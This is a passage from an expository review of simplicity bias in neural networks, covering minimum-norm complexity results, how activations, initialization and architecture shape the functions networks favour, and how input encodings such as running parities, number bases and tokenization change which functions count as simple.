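### Why the function matters, and what it leaves out

A network's accuracy on new data depends only on the function it computes, so the weight settings (1, 1) and (100, 0.01), which compute the same function, must do equally well on every test. If a complexity measure assigns them different values, that difference cannot help predict generalization. This irrelevant variation may be small among networks with similar scales, which would explain why weight-based measures sometimes predict generalization within one architecture but fail across several.

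The drawback is that a function-space measure cannot distinguish two internal algorithms that produce the same outputs. Consider two networks whose inputs are bits. The first has one hidden unit and copies x₁. The second adds the outputs of two hidden units:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The first of these units outputs 1 only when both bits are 1, and the second only when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. Their sum equals x₁ on all four inputs, so every function-space measure gives the two networks the same score, even though the two-unit network also reads x₂, which doesn't affect the output. The difference shows up when someone alters the two-unit network, since deleting its second hidden unit leaves a network that computes x₁ AND x₂.

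Weight-based measures can reflect such a difference in method, but they can also vary when the method is the same. The two-unit network has more nonzero weights than the copying network, which reflects its more roundabout method. But (100, 0.01) has a far larger norm than (1, 1), even though the method is identical. A high norm alone is therefore not evidence of a complicated algorithm.

### When the smallest norm measures the function

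One can turn any weight-based score into a function-space measure by taking the lowest score among all the weights that compute a function. For the squared norm, with a conventional factor of ½,

R(f) = min ½‖θ‖² over all θ with f_θ = f

In the two-weight network, ½(a² + b²) is at least |ab|, with equality when |a| = |b|. So R(f) is |ab|, which rescaling cannot change. Describing R(f) in terms of the function alone is harder.

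Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, solved this for networks with one input and one hidden layer of ReLUs. Each unit contributes a bend at some point on the input line, and the slope changes there by |ab|, which is also the lowest cost of that unit. Adding up the units gives the total amount by which the slope changes, or the integral of the absolute second derivative. The complete answer has one more term:

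R(f) = max( ∫|f″(x)| dx , |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| )

The extra term, which adds the slopes at the far left and far right, gives sloped straight lines a nonzero complexity. ReLU(x) has complexity 1, and |x| has complexity 2 because its slope goes from −1 to 1. The line f(x) = x has no curvature but also has complexity 2, because it takes two units, one for each half of the line. A ReLU therefore counts as simpler than a straight line of the same slope. On a bounded range of inputs, though, a single unit that bends outside the range can produce the line, which lowers its complexity to 1.

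The theorem assumes an unlimited number of hidden units, although about as many units as data points are enough to fit a dataset. The penalty must also exclude the biases, so that a unit can place its bend anywhere without increasing the penalty. The result concerns the lowest penalized loss, not whether training reaches it. Even under these conditions, the norm may not determine a single function. Joining the data points with straight segments, and adding suitable lines beyond the end points, always achieves the minimum, but a curve through the same points can also achieve it if its slope changes gradually by the same total amount. Savarese and colleagues trained networks with 20 and 100 hidden units on the same ten points, and both reached the minimum but computed different functions.

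*A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie, Willett and colleagues, 2019) gives the correct generalization to several inputs using the Radon transform, which records a function's integrals over flat slices of the input space. Savarese and colleagues had shown that adding up curvature in all directions doesn't work, by finding a function whose correspondingly normalized total is zero but whose norm is positive.

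### When the smallest norm counts the parts of a formula

Mingard's (2025) Oxford thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, gives the smallest norm a logical meaning for Boolean functions. Mingard restricted the first-layer weights of a network with one hidden layer to −1, 0 and 1. Each hidden unit then represents one term of an OR-of-ANDs formula. A weight of 1 means the input bit must be 1, −1 means it must be 0, and 0 means it can be either. The unit's bias is 1 minus the number of weights equal to 1, so the unit outputs 1 when the input meets all these conditions and 0 otherwise. The output layer combines the units with OR and can negate the result.

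Each nonzero weight in the first layer is one literal, a mention of an input bit or its negation. The squared norm of that layer is the number of literals, and its minimum over all networks computing f is the length of the shortest formula for f. Copying x₁ through two units, as above, takes four literals instead of the one needed to copy it directly. The result requires the restricted weights and biases, and at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ hidden units if the network is to represent every function of n input bits.

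Counting literals instead of terms breaks the tie between a copied bit and AND. With seven inputs, the copied bit needs 1 literal, AND needs 7, majority needs 140 and parity needs 448. The smallest norm therefore ranks the copied bit as simpler than AND. Degree gives the same order, while average sensitivity and entropy give the opposite one.

Random weights in this same network produce AND more often than a copy of x₁. If each first-layer weight is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, a network copies x₁ only if nearly every hidden unit requires the same value of x₁. With 64 units, the probability of this is below 10⁻³⁰. For AND, the network can compute the negation, "at least one bit is 0", with almost any large collection of units that all reject the all-ones input. According to Mingard's formulas, the negative logarithm of the probability grows in proportion to 2ⁿ for the copied bit, but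 no faster than (4/3)ⁿ for AND. A very simple network can therefore compute a function that very few networks compute.

Weight decay brings simplicity in the weights closer to simplicity in the function. Mingard estimated that a penalty of strength λ multiplies the probability of each function by roughly e^(−λK), where K is the length of its shortest formula, assuming that the lowest-norm networks for each function dominate. In experiments with seven bits, the penalty helped networks learn the parity of up to four of the bits. For four-bit parity, the network recovered exactly the shortest formula, which has eight terms. Accuracy stayed poor for the parity of six and seven bits. Because ordinary SGD does not work on weights limited to three values, these runs used a random search that accepts or rejects individual changes to the weights.

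### When the smallest norm measures program length

The smallest norm can even track Kolmogorov complexity. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studied looped transformers, which apply the same block of weights again and again and can therefore run any program. When every weight is a multiple of a fixed step δ, the smallest norm needed to compute f satisfies

min ‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

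where ‖θ‖ₚᵖ is the sum of the weights' absolute values raised to a power p of at least 1, and the sign ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. In one direction of the proof, a list of the nonzero weights and their positions serves as a program for f. In the other, the positions of the nonzero weights encode the shortest program, which the rest of the network then runs. Each position carries about log₂ K(f) bits, hence the logarithm.

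This result guarantees the right order for two functions only when both are complex enough and their complexities differ by more than a small percentage, so it does not settle the order of short functions such as AND and parity. It also applies only to minimum-norm weights, not to the weights that training finds. Musat lists several features of training that push towards small norms, including early stopping and noise, but also cites work that found other biases. Random weights again behave differently from minimum-norm weights. As looped transformers with independent random weights grow, either almost none have a small norm or almost all never produce any output.

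Jacot's *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (2025) relates a weighted sum of a ResNet's absolute weights to the size of the smallest circuit that approximates a function, though the match is looser than Musat's. Depending on the network, small weights can thus mean that the function bends little, or that it has a short formula, a small circuit or a short program. In Mingard's network, parity on n bits needs n · 2ⁿ⁻¹ nonzero weights in the first layer, a number that roughly doubles with each added bit, whereas a looped transformer can compute parity for strings of every length with one fixed set of weights.

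## Does the network's design decide which functions it treats as simple?

The results linking norms to formulas and programs concern the smallest weights that could compute a function. Experiments on random and trained networks show how a network's design affects the functions it actually produces.

Design could matter in two ways. Suppose that random weights in a design A produce each function f with probability

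P_A(f) ∝ 2^(−α_A · C(f))

If all designs share one complexity measure C and differ only in the strength of their bias, α_A, then any two designs with positive α agree on which of two functions is likelier. But each design might have its own measure C_A, and then two designs can rank the same two functions in opposite orders. Showing that designs differ in their ranking, and not just in the strength of their bias, requires finding such a pair of functions.

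A weak bias towards simplicity is easy to mistake for a bias towards complexity, because complex functions far outnumber simple ones. There are roughly 2^K functions of complexity K, so if the probability of drawing each one falls as 2^(−αK), the share of random draws at that level grows as 2^((1−α)K). With α = 0.9, a draw is about 1,000 times likelier to land at a given level than at one 100 bits lower, even though each function at the lower level is 2⁹⁰ times likelier than each function at the higher one. Mingard, Rees and colleagues point out in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025; preprint 2023) that even an α slightly below 1 makes overfitting likely.

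### Random networks built from different parts

Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, examined multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. Their networks had two inputs and one output. For each random draw of weights, they computed the output on a 64 × 64 grid of points and displayed it as a grayscale picture. They drew biases uniformly between −1 and 1, and weights uniformly between −s and s, with

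s = m √(6 / (n_in + n_out))

where n_in and n_out are the numbers of units that a layer connects. Setting m = 1 gives a standard starting scheme, and a larger m gives larger weights.

They scored each picture in three ways. The Fourier measure splits it into waves and takes their average frequency, weighted by strength:

C(f) = Σ |f̃(k)| · ‖k‖ / Σ |f̃(k)|

where |f̃(k)| is the strength of the wave with frequency k. The polynomial measure does the same with polynomials of increasing order in place of waves. For compressibility, they rounded the outputs to ten levels, read the grid column by column, and counted the entries in the dictionary that a Lempel-Ziv algorithm builds.

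| Component | Complexity of random networks |
|---|---|
| ReLU | Low at every depth and weight size tested |
| GELU, Swish, SELU (relatives of ReLU) | Low, rising slightly with depth and weight size |
| Tanh, Gaussian, sine | Rises steeply with depth and weight size |
| Layer normalization | Removes the effect of weight size |
| Residual connections | Keep complexity low at every depth |
| Gating (multiplying signals together) | Raises complexity, especially with depth and large weights |
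| Width | No effect |

The first three rows are activation functions, which each unit applies to its weighted sum of inputs, z. With ReLU, multiplying the weights by a factor m only multiplies the network's output by a constant, apart from the effect of the biases, and that constant cancels in the Fourier measure. But tanh(mz) changes from a gentle slope to a sharp step as m grows, and sin(mz) oscillates m times as fast as sin(z). Layer normalization rescales the signals in each layer to a fixed spread, which cancels m for every activation function. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, so part of the signal bypasses the activation function.

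The three measures correlated closely across these networks, but they can disagree on individual pictures. Fine, regular stripes have a high average frequency but compress well, much as parity has maximal sensitivity but a short program. The correlation suggests that random networks seldom produce such pictures. A single score can also hide differences between pictures. The supplement to *Neural Redshift* notes that a mixture of slow and fast waves can score the same as waves of medium speed, although the random networks tested always had a single peak in their frequencies. Different activations also produced distinctive patterns that none of the measures captured.

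The same components also affected complexity in GPT-2, an early language model. Teney and colleagues gave it random weights, used it to generate 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens, and measured their LZ complexity. The standard version, with GELU, produced fairly compressible sequences. Replacing GELU with ReLU lowered the complexity, while tanh and sine raised it.

These experiments measure the typical complexity of a random draw. As the example with α = 0.9 shows, typical complexity can be high even with a bias towards each simple function. The results therefore show that the strength of the bias depends on design, but not whether designs rank functions differently.

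### Does the bias survive training?

Teney and colleagues propose that each architecture has a preferred complexity, visible in networks with random weights, and that a higher preferred complexity leads to more complex trained networks. They also propose that, of two architectures, the one whose trained networks are closer in complexity to the target function generalizes better.

To test this, they trained networks to add up several integers and decide whether the remainder after dividing by M fell in the lower half of its range. They used M = 10, 7 and 4, and the smaller M is, the faster the answer alternates as the sum grows. ReLU networks could fit the training data perfectly for all three values but generalized only for M = 10. Some networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine activations solved all three versions when the researchers multiplied the input to each activation by a suitable constant.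 The best constant was larger for the faster-alternating versions, as the proposal predicts, but some activations failed at every setting. A matching level of complexity therefore helped but wasn't enough, so the claim about generalization can't hold as a strict rule.

Another experiment paired handwritten digits with a band of color, both of which predicted the label. With tanh, Gaussian and sine activations, small constants led networks to rely on the color, the simpler cue. The networks recognized the digits best at an intermediate constant.

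The supplement also reports a test of whether a trained network's complexity depends on how its weights are arranged. The researchers trained networks to reproduce a photograph, then shuffled the weights within each layer, which destroyed their arrangement but kept their sizes. ReLU networks fell back to low complexity, while networks with tanh, Gaussian and sine activations kept some of the complexity they had gained in training. A complex function in a ReLU network therefore depends on a precise arrangement of weights, which gradient descent can find but random sampling almost never does.

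### Tasks that reward more complex functions

If the activation function controls the bias, one can search for the activation that best suits each task. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, defining the activation as a line through about 50 adjustable points. They trained a new network with the activation held fixed, then adjusted the points to improve accuracy on held-out examples, and repeated these two steps. They measured complexity by total variation, which is how much the network's output rises and falls along a straight path between two training examples, averaged over many such paths.

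Learning the activation function brought almost no improvement in image classification. Starting from ReLU, the search ended at a curve much like GELU, which was already a popular choice. On MNIST, accuracy was roughly 94% to 97% for both ReLU and learned activations. When the researchers instead trained networks to output the digit as a number and rounded the result, accuracy ranged from roughly 45% to 75%. In that setting, the best activations were learned from scratch, and more complex networks tended to be more accurate.

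Across 16 tabular data sets, such as credit records, ReLU networks generally did worse than boosted decision trees, a standard method for such data. Learned activations closed the gap. The best level of complexity varied between data sets. It was low for credit-card defaults, where ReLU did quite well.

The largest gains came on 22 algorithmic tasks, such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder. An activation function learned on all the tasks together scored 61.5%, compared with 19.9% for ReLU. Activation functions learned on a single task averaged 54.0% across all 22. Each score combines results expressed as a fraction of the best accuracy or the best training speed on a task, although the text calls the scores accuracies. On addition modulo 27, a learned activation function reached high test accuracy about ten times as fast as ReLU.

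An activation tuned to a task has an advantage over a fixed one, so we would expect some improvement on every task. Learned activations gave almost no gain on image classification, which makes their gains on other tasks more informative. Still, complexity did not account for all of the gains. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, ReLU networks and networks with learned activations differed in accuracy at the same total variation.

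### Ordered and chaotic networks

Mingard and colleagues kept a ten-layer tanh network and changed only σ, the spread of its random starting weights, whereas changing the activation alters many things at once. When σ is small, the network is in the ordered regime, where each layer brings the signals from two similar inputs closer together, so the outputs tend to match. When σ is large, the network is in the chaotic regime, where each layer pushes the signals apart, and after several layers similar inputs can give unrelated outputs. Extra depth strengthens the effects of the chaotic regime.

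Raising σ from 1 to 8 flattens the prior over functions so much that most functions drawn from it are complex. In ReLU networks, however, the prior barely changes with σ, which is consistent with the results on random pictures.

Mingard and colleagues trained both tanh networks on half of the seven-bit inputs, from 1,000 random starts. On the other half, the chaotic network made far more errors than the other network when the target was simple. The gap narrowed as targets grew more complex, and both networks did badly on very complex targets. In a related test with 100 training inputs, they measured the LZ complexity of 10,000 solutions from each network. No solution from the network with σ = 1 was much above 70, and none from the network with σ = 8 was much below it.

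Could something other than the prior explain the difference? To check, they predicted the complexity of trained networks from random ones:

P(K | S) ∝ P(K) × (1 − ε(K))^m

P(K) is the share of random draws with complexity K, m is the number of training examples, and ε(K) is the error rate of the functions at that complexity closest to the target. A function wrong on 10% of inputs fits 64 random examples with probability 0.9⁶⁴, about 1 in 850. A prior with α = 0.9 would roughly cancel that penalty for a function 100 bits more complex than the target. The last factor in the formula depends only on the target and the data, so any difference between the predictions for the two networks comes from the prior. The predictions matched the main pattern in the trained networks for several targets and training-set sizes.

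The evidence from images is less direct. Test error on MNIST and CIFAR-10 rose with σ and with depth, and random networks with a larger σ had higher critical sample ratios. Mislabeling a quarter or half of the MNIST training images, which makes the target more complex, narrowed the gap between networks. But larger starting weights can also change how the optimizer behaves. Das and colleagues found that the size of the starting weights mostly stopped affecting accuracy under Adam. Mingard and colleagues used SGD in their image experiments, though they report broadly similar behavior with other optimizers for Boolean functions.

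These experiments are the clearest evidence that design can change the strength of a bias. With the same architecture, activation and complexity measure, probability still falls as LZ complexity rises, but less steeply. The researchers could not strengthen the bias much beyond its level at σ = 1.

### Transformers, LSTMs and noise

Bhattamishra and colleagues compared the average sensitivity of transformers and LSTMs. With weights drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, random transformers mostly computed functions of very low sensitivity. Random LSTMs computed functions of much higher sensitivity, though still lower than that of randomly chosen functions. With standard starting weights, both had low sensitivity, but the transformers' was lower. Transformers also ended with lower sensitivity when the researchers trained both on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels until they made no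 training errors.

Transformers were also better at ignoring wrong labels. On ten random functions that each depended on 5 of 50 input bits, with 10% of the training labels flipped, transformers generalized perfectly every time. LSTMs fitted all the training labels, including the wrong ones, and scored below 75% on new strings. On two sets of movie reviews, however, transformers did not end with lower sensitivity than LSTMs.

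Flipping bits in the inputs creates a different problem, because it can make a simpler function predict the labels better than the function that produced them. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) computed each label from a clean string, then flipped each bit of the string with probability p before showing it to the network. They tested whether the network would learn the function that had produced the labels. If that function is the AND of two bits and a noisy string shows two ones, both original bits were 1 with probability (1 − p)², which is below one half once p exceeds about 0.29. Above that noise level, the best guess is always 0, and a network that minimizes its errors should learn a constant.

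Parity and majority over an odd number of bits are exceptions, because the function itself remains the best predictor on noisy strings. Transformers did well on both. For majorities of 3 or 5 bits hidden among 20 to 50, the median transformer beat the best of 300 LSTMs at modest noise levels. Most functions behave more like AND. For a random function of many bits n, Peters and colleagues estimate the average sensitivity of the best noisy predictor as

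(n/π) · arccos( 2p(1 − p) / (p² + (1 − p)²) )

This falls from 0.5n without noise to about 0.43n when p is 0.1 and 0.24n when p is 0.3. Across 3,200 random functions with 5 to 8 relevant bits, transformers nearly reached the best possible accuracy on noisy strings but usually failed to recover the original function.

That failure need not come from simplicity bias, since a learner with no bias would also choose the better predictor. The researchers therefore built a "trap", a target for which a much less sensitive function predicts the noisy data almost equally well. Transformers moved towards the less sensitive function. LSTMs also missed the target, but by memorizing the training data. When the researchers added a term to the loss that rewarded sensitivity, transformers could learn the target, but only if the size of the reward fell in a narrow range. (The abstract wrongly describes this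 term as a penalty on high sensitivity.) The trap results are good evidence that transformers' bias towards low sensitivity is strong enough to decide between functions that fit almost equally well.

In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) made a similar comparison between transformers and MLPs. Each label was the parity of a hidden half of d input bits, and in some runs a fixed share of the labels was wrong. Transformers tolerated wrong labels better than MLPs did, but were worse at handling large d. With 80,000 clean examples and 10,000 training steps, the MLP reliably learned parity up to d = 22. In the same number of steps, the transformer reached d = 16 at best, with only 8,000 examples, and failed above d = 10 when every example was new.

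A stronger simplicity bias in transformers would fit this pattern, but Paren's networks differed in other ways. The transformer had about 35 times as many weights, and only it used weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units during training), both of which discourage memorizing wrong labels. Some of the transformer's failures were also due simply to slow learning. At d = 18 with 80,000 examples, it got only 50.6% of its training examples right after 10,000 steps. When Paren allowed 100,000 steps, it reached 100% on both training and test data.

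### Do designs rank the same functions differently?

The learned activations are a first hint that it does. For addition with a remainder, the search by Teney and colleagues produced sine-like curves whose frequency depended on the divisor. A sine unit repeats by itself, whereas a ReLU network has to build a repeating pattern out of many bends. Changing the activation is like changing the programming language, so that a pattern that once took many instructions becomes a single built-in command.

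They also trained networks on pictures that joined an MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph, where either half predicted the label. ReLU networks relied on the digit and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. Networks with an activation function tuned for the photograph relied on it more. With long enough training, though, these networks went back to relying mainly on the simpler features, so the activation function may have affected which features they learned first more than which they ended up using.

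Parity provides stronger evidence. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on 30,000 strings of 40 bits. One target was the parity of all 40 bits, which has an average sensitivity of 40, the highest possible. The other was the parity of four of the bits, which has a sensitivity of 4. LSTMs easily learned the parity of all 40 bits, while transformers struggled even to fit the training data. On four-bit parity, transformers generalized well, while LSTMs fitted every training example but stayed near 50% accuracy on new strings.

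This reversal can't come from both architectures having the same bias towards low sensitivity in different strengths. Even with a weaker bias than a transformer, an LSTM should still learn the function with sensitivity 4 at least as easily as the one with sensitivity 40. Bhattamishra and colleagues suggest that each architecture suits a different kind of machine. An LSTM reads a string one bit at a time and updates a memory, like an automaton. The parity of all 40 bits needs only two memory states, odd and even, while the parity of four chosen bits also requires keeping track of the position in the string. Researchers have linked transformers to shallow circuits of AND and OR gates, for which four-bit parity is much easier. Written as an OR of ANDs, four-bit parity takes 8 terms, while 40-bit parity takes 2³⁹, or about 550 billion. Which function is simpler therefore depends on whether we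 count memory states or terms.

The reversal has limits. With strings of up to 20 bits, both architectures learned both kinds of parity, and they performed similarly on related tasks with strings of varying length. Slow learning may also partly explain the transformers' trouble with 40-bit parity, as it did at d = 18 in Paren's experiment. It can't explain the LSTMs' failure on four-bit parity, because they had already fitted all the training data with some other function.

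Studying random networks before training avoids the question of learning speed. Bhattamishra and colleagues drew 10 million small LSTMs at random and found that about 1 in 30,000 computed the parity of five bits, whereas a uniform choice among functions would find it less than once in two billion tries. None of 10 million random transformers computed it. The functions that random LSTMs compute have low sensitivity on average, yet parity, the most sensitive function of all, appears more than 60,000 times as often as it would under a uniform choice. A fuller test would also count how often the same networks compute a less sensitive function, such as the parity of two of the five bits. This would show whether one architecture produces five-bit parity more often than the less sensitive function while the other does the reverse.

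## Does the way inputs are encoded change what is simple?

Changing a network's activation function can simplify a pattern that the network previously had to build from many pieces. Changing how the inputs are encoded can do the same without changing the network. An encoding is the rule that turns an object, such as a number or a position in a picture, into the values the network receives. It is lossless if those values always determine the object.

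### A lossless change that reverses a ranking

We can replace seven input bits x₁ to x₇ with running parities z₁ to z₇, where zᵢ is 1 if the number of ones among x₁ to xᵢ is odd. The string 1011000 becomes 1101111. This neither adds nor removes information, because the original bits can be recovered: x₁ equals z₁, and each later xᵢ is 1 exactly when zᵢ₋₁ and zᵢ differ.

In the new encoding, the parity of all seven original bits is just z₇. Its average sensitivity and degree fall from 7 to 1, and its shortest OR-of-ANDs formula shrinks from 64 terms to 1. Copying x₇ now means checking whether z₆ and z₇ differ, so its score rises from 1 to 2 on all three measures. All three therefore now rank parity as simpler than the copied bit, reversing the original order. AND and majority happen to keep their average sensitivities of 0.11 and 2.19.

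The reversal also affects which functions a network can compute. With weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, a seven-input perceptron that receives the original bits copies x₇ with probability 2⁻⁷/7!, or 1 in 645,120, and can never compute parity. If it receives the running parities instead, it computes parity with that same probability and can never copy x₇.

If an encoding E turns each input x into E(x), a network that outputs f(x) must compute f∘E⁻¹ on the encoded input. Under a complexity measure C, the function the network computes therefore has complexity C(f∘E⁻¹), which can differ from C(f).

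Entropy does not have this problem, because a lossless encoding does not change how many inputs give the output 1. But any measure that gives different scores to functions with equally many such inputs does have it. If f and g output 1 on equally many inputs, we can pair each input where f is 1 with one where g is 1, and each input where f is 0 with one where g is 0. This pairing is a lossless encoding that turns f into g, so a measure that does not depend on the encoding must give them the same score. Parity and the copied bit both output 1 on 64 inputs, so any measure that separates them depends on the encoding.

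### The order of the truth table

Even with the encoding fixed, LZ complexity depends on the order in which we list the inputs, which is usually numerical. We can instead list them in the numerical order of their running parities, without changing the function or the network.

| Function | Sensitivity, original bits | Sensitivity, running parities | LZ, numerical order | LZ, running-parity order |
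|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.11 | 0.11 | 17.5 | 24.5 |
| Copy of x₇ | 1 | 2 | 21 | 28 |
| Parity | 7 | 1 | 91 | 21 |

Valle Pérez and colleagues consider the effect of the order in which inputs are listed negligible as long as the order is simple. Mingard and colleagues add that a complicated order would itself take extra bits to specify. If those bits weren't counted, listing all the inputs with output 0 first would make any evenly split function look trivial.

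The running-parity order is itself simple. It is known as the Gray code, and each input in it differs from the previous one in exactly one bit. Changing one bit flips the parity, so parity's output string becomes 010101… and its score falls from 91 to 21. A short program converts one order into the other, so the reordering hardly changes a function's Kolmogorov complexity. It has a large effect on parity's LZ complexity, but the effect is probably negligible for most functions, since they look patternless in either order.

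Other measures depend on the order of the variables. *A Matrix Product State Representation of Boolean Functions* (2025) represents a function as a chain of matrices, one for each input. For a function such as "x₀ and x₁, or x₂ and x₃, or …", the matrices stay small if paired variables are adjacent. If the order instead puts one variable from every pair first and all their partners after, the largest matrix roughly doubles in size with each added pair.

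### Four encodings for a quantum network

A quantum neural network encodes its input as a quantum state, transforms that state with an adjustable circuit, and measures the result. *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (Pointing, 2024) kept the circuit flexible enough to represent any transformation and compared four encodings of five input bits, using 100,000 random circuit settings for each.

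Basis encoding gives each bit string a state that doesn't overlap with any other string's. Random networks showed no bias with this encoding, and Pointing proves that the same is true of any fully flexible circuit. Amplitude encoding treats the bits as coordinates of a single vector, so strings with 1s in the same positions have overlapping states. With this encoding, random networks favored functions with low LZ complexity.

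The other two encodings were the ZZ feature map, which sets angles in the circuit from products of the inputs, and a random layer with ReLU. Likely functions also had low LZ complexity under these encodings, so by that measure alone, both would have appeared to have a simplicity bias. To distinguish a bias towards low LZ complexity from one towards low entropy, Pointing found settings that fitted 16 of the 32 inputs and tested them on the rest. Under the ZZ feature map, some targets with low LZ complexity but an even split of outputs had test errors near 50%, the rate for guessing. Pointing concludes that both encodings produce a bias towards low entropy only. The ZZ feature map did generalize well on parity, which has high LZ complexity, because its design favours that function.

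Amplitude encoding came closest to producing an ordinary simplicity bias, but it also restricted what the network could compute. A three-bit network cannot produce parity or its negation, and a four-bit network cannot produce at least 5,612 of the 65,536 possible functions. Pointing contrasts these networks with classical ones, whose simplicity bias it calls inherent. The perceptron example suggests that this contrast is overstated, since encoding the inputs as running parities would change a classical network's bias too.

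Wadhwa, Bhowmick and colleagues (2026), in *Model selection in hybrid quantum neural networks*, used the same kind of test to choose designs before training. They ranked variants of a transformer by how strongly their random versions were biased towards low LZ complexity. On CIFAR-10, the ten highest-ranked variants reached test accuracies of about 47% to 48%, compared with 44% to 46% for the ten lowest. The variants differed in more than their encoding, and the score does not distinguish a bias towards low LZ complexity from one towards low entropy.

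### Sines and cosines as inputs

For continuous inputs, the encoding can decide which frequencies a network learns quickly. Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, trained MLPs to take the position of a pixel and output its color. Networks that received the raw coordinates produced blurry pictures. The researchers then replaced each position v with a list of waves:

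γ(v) = [cos(2πb₁·v), sin(2πb₁·v), …, cos(2πb_m·v), sin(2πb_m·v)]

Here b₁ to b_m set the frequencies. A rapid oscillation across the picture is a complicated function of v, but it can be a single entry in this list.

A standard approximation for very wide networks trained in small steps explains the effect. It splits the training error into components, each of which shrinks over t steps by a factor of roughly

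e^(−ηλᵢt)

where η is the learning rate and λᵢ depends on the network and the encoding. With raw coordinates, λᵢ falls steeply as frequency rises. A component whose λᵢ is 100 times smaller needs 100 times as many steps to shrink by the same factor, so in practice the network may never learn it. Adding waves to the input raises λᵢ for high frequencies.

Tancik and colleagues trained each network on a quarter of an image's pixels and tested it on the rest. Encoding the input with 256 random frequencies raised a standard quality score from 19.3 to 25.6 decibels for natural images and from 18.4 to 30.5 for images of text. These gains correspond to cutting the squared error by factors of about 4 and 16. The longer input also gives the first layer more weights, but this can't fully explain the improvement, because the results depended strongly on the spread of the frequencies even when their number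 stayed the same.

When the researchers fitted a one-dimensional function from 32 points, strengthening the high frequencies kept reducing the training error, but the test error was lowest at an intermediate setting. Gradient descent barely changed the frequencies when it was free to adjust them, so the designer still had to choose them.

### The same arithmetic in 56 number bases

Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, varied the encoding while keeping the task and the network design fixed. The task is to take an odd number n, repeatedly replace it with (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even, and then halve it until the result is odd. Starting from 7, this gives 11, 17, 26 and 13, so the answer is 13. They trained 56 transformers on about 300 million examples each, with n up to 10¹², and used a different base to write the numbers for each transformer,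 from 2 to 57.

Accuracy was 99.7% in bases 24 and 32, 37% in base 11 and 25% in base 3. It was above 99% in base 56 but about 56% in base 55, although numbers are almost the same length in both. Length does not explain the wider pattern either, since accuracy was much higher in base 2, where numbers have up to 40 digits, than in base 57, where they have at most 7.

The base matters because the lengths of the calculation's two loops depend on the last binary digits of n. In base 24, the final digit alone determines the last three binary digits, because 24 is divisible by 8. In base 3, even telling whether n is odd requires every digit, because n is odd exactly when the sum of its digits is odd. As with the running parities, a property that depends on one symbol in one encoding is a parity over all the symbols in another.

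Converting an input to a better encoding appears to be hard for a network to learn. Charton and Narayanan trained further transformers solely to convert between bases, and only eight models reached 98% accuracy, all in cases where one base was a multiple of the other. The odd-base models still learned to sort some inputs by their binary endings, but how they did so remains unknown.

A lossless encoding can also be hard to undo in principle. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that the total information in two pieces of data does not depend on which comes first, by Shannon's measure or, up to a constant, Kolmogorov's. Both measures assume unlimited computing power. With limited computing power, the order can matter. For example, multiplying two primes is easy, but factoring their product can be very hard. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on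 chess games written either as the moves followed by the final board, or as the board followed by the moves. The data were harder to predict with the board first, and the researchers estimated that the models also extracted more structure from them. The gap vanished when the models had little computing power.

In every base, the transformers learned the same groups of inputs in the same order, beginning with those that need one step of each loop. The groups learned first are also the most common in the data, so the shared order may reflect frequency instead of simplicity. Frequency does not explain the advantage of even bases. When Charton and Narayanan made long first loops more common in training, odd-base accuracy fell to almost zero, while most even bases stayed above 80%.

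### Input and output formats

Changing the base changes how both the questions and the answers are written. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) varied the two separately in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*. Language models read and write text in chunks called tokens, and a number such as 578 can be one token or three. The researchers trained small transformers on three-digit addition with all four combinations of input and output format, writing the units digit first.

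They conclude that the output format drives the difference. A model that writes single digits can work out one digit at a time, while a model that writes whole numbers has to find all three digits in one step. Consistent with this, the internal signals of the digit-writing models just before answering held little information about any digit except the first, while those of the whole-number models held information about all three. But the input format also affected accuracy. For the five best saved versions of each model, whole-number output was 98.9% accurate when the input came as digits and 85.3% accurate when it came as whole numbers.

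Large models trained on many formats seem less sensitive to such changes. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) found that they could mostly treat differently formatted numbers alike in arithmetic, though they were generally less accurate with unusual formats. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, did consistently worse when the numbers had special formatting.

### Are natural encodings an exception?

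One could object that the reversals above depend on contrived encodings, and that "simple" should mean simple in the natural encoding. People choose encodings that suit the task. They keep neighboring pixels together for an image classifier instead of feeding it running parities, and they write numbers so that each position has a fixed meaning.

This reply lets us keep using simplicity bias to explain generalization on ordinary data. The claim that networks favor functions that are simple in the encodings people use is meaningful, and it can be true even if other encodings would reverse which functions are simpler. But some of the credit for good generalization then belongs to whoever chose the encoding, because the network's bias helps as a result of someone having arranged the data so that useful patterns are simple.

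Even if we accept the reply, simplicity still depends on more than the function, and the reply doesn't always single out one encoding. Base 10 is the natural choice for people, yet base 24 worked better on Charton and Narayanan's task. Language models often inherit their number format from their tokenizer. As *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) explains, most tokenizers are designed to compress text, not to reflect what numerals mean. Qwen models and early Llama models split numbers into single digits, while newer Llama models have separate tokens for numbers of up to three digits. Both formats are in ordinary use, so common use doesn't tell us which one is natural.

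Each layer of a network also encodes the input for the next layer, and nobody chooses this encoding. "Contains a dog" is a very complicated function of pixels, but it may be a simple function of the signals in a late layer. A claim about which functions are simple for the later layers must refer to those signals, which change during training.

### Naming the encoding

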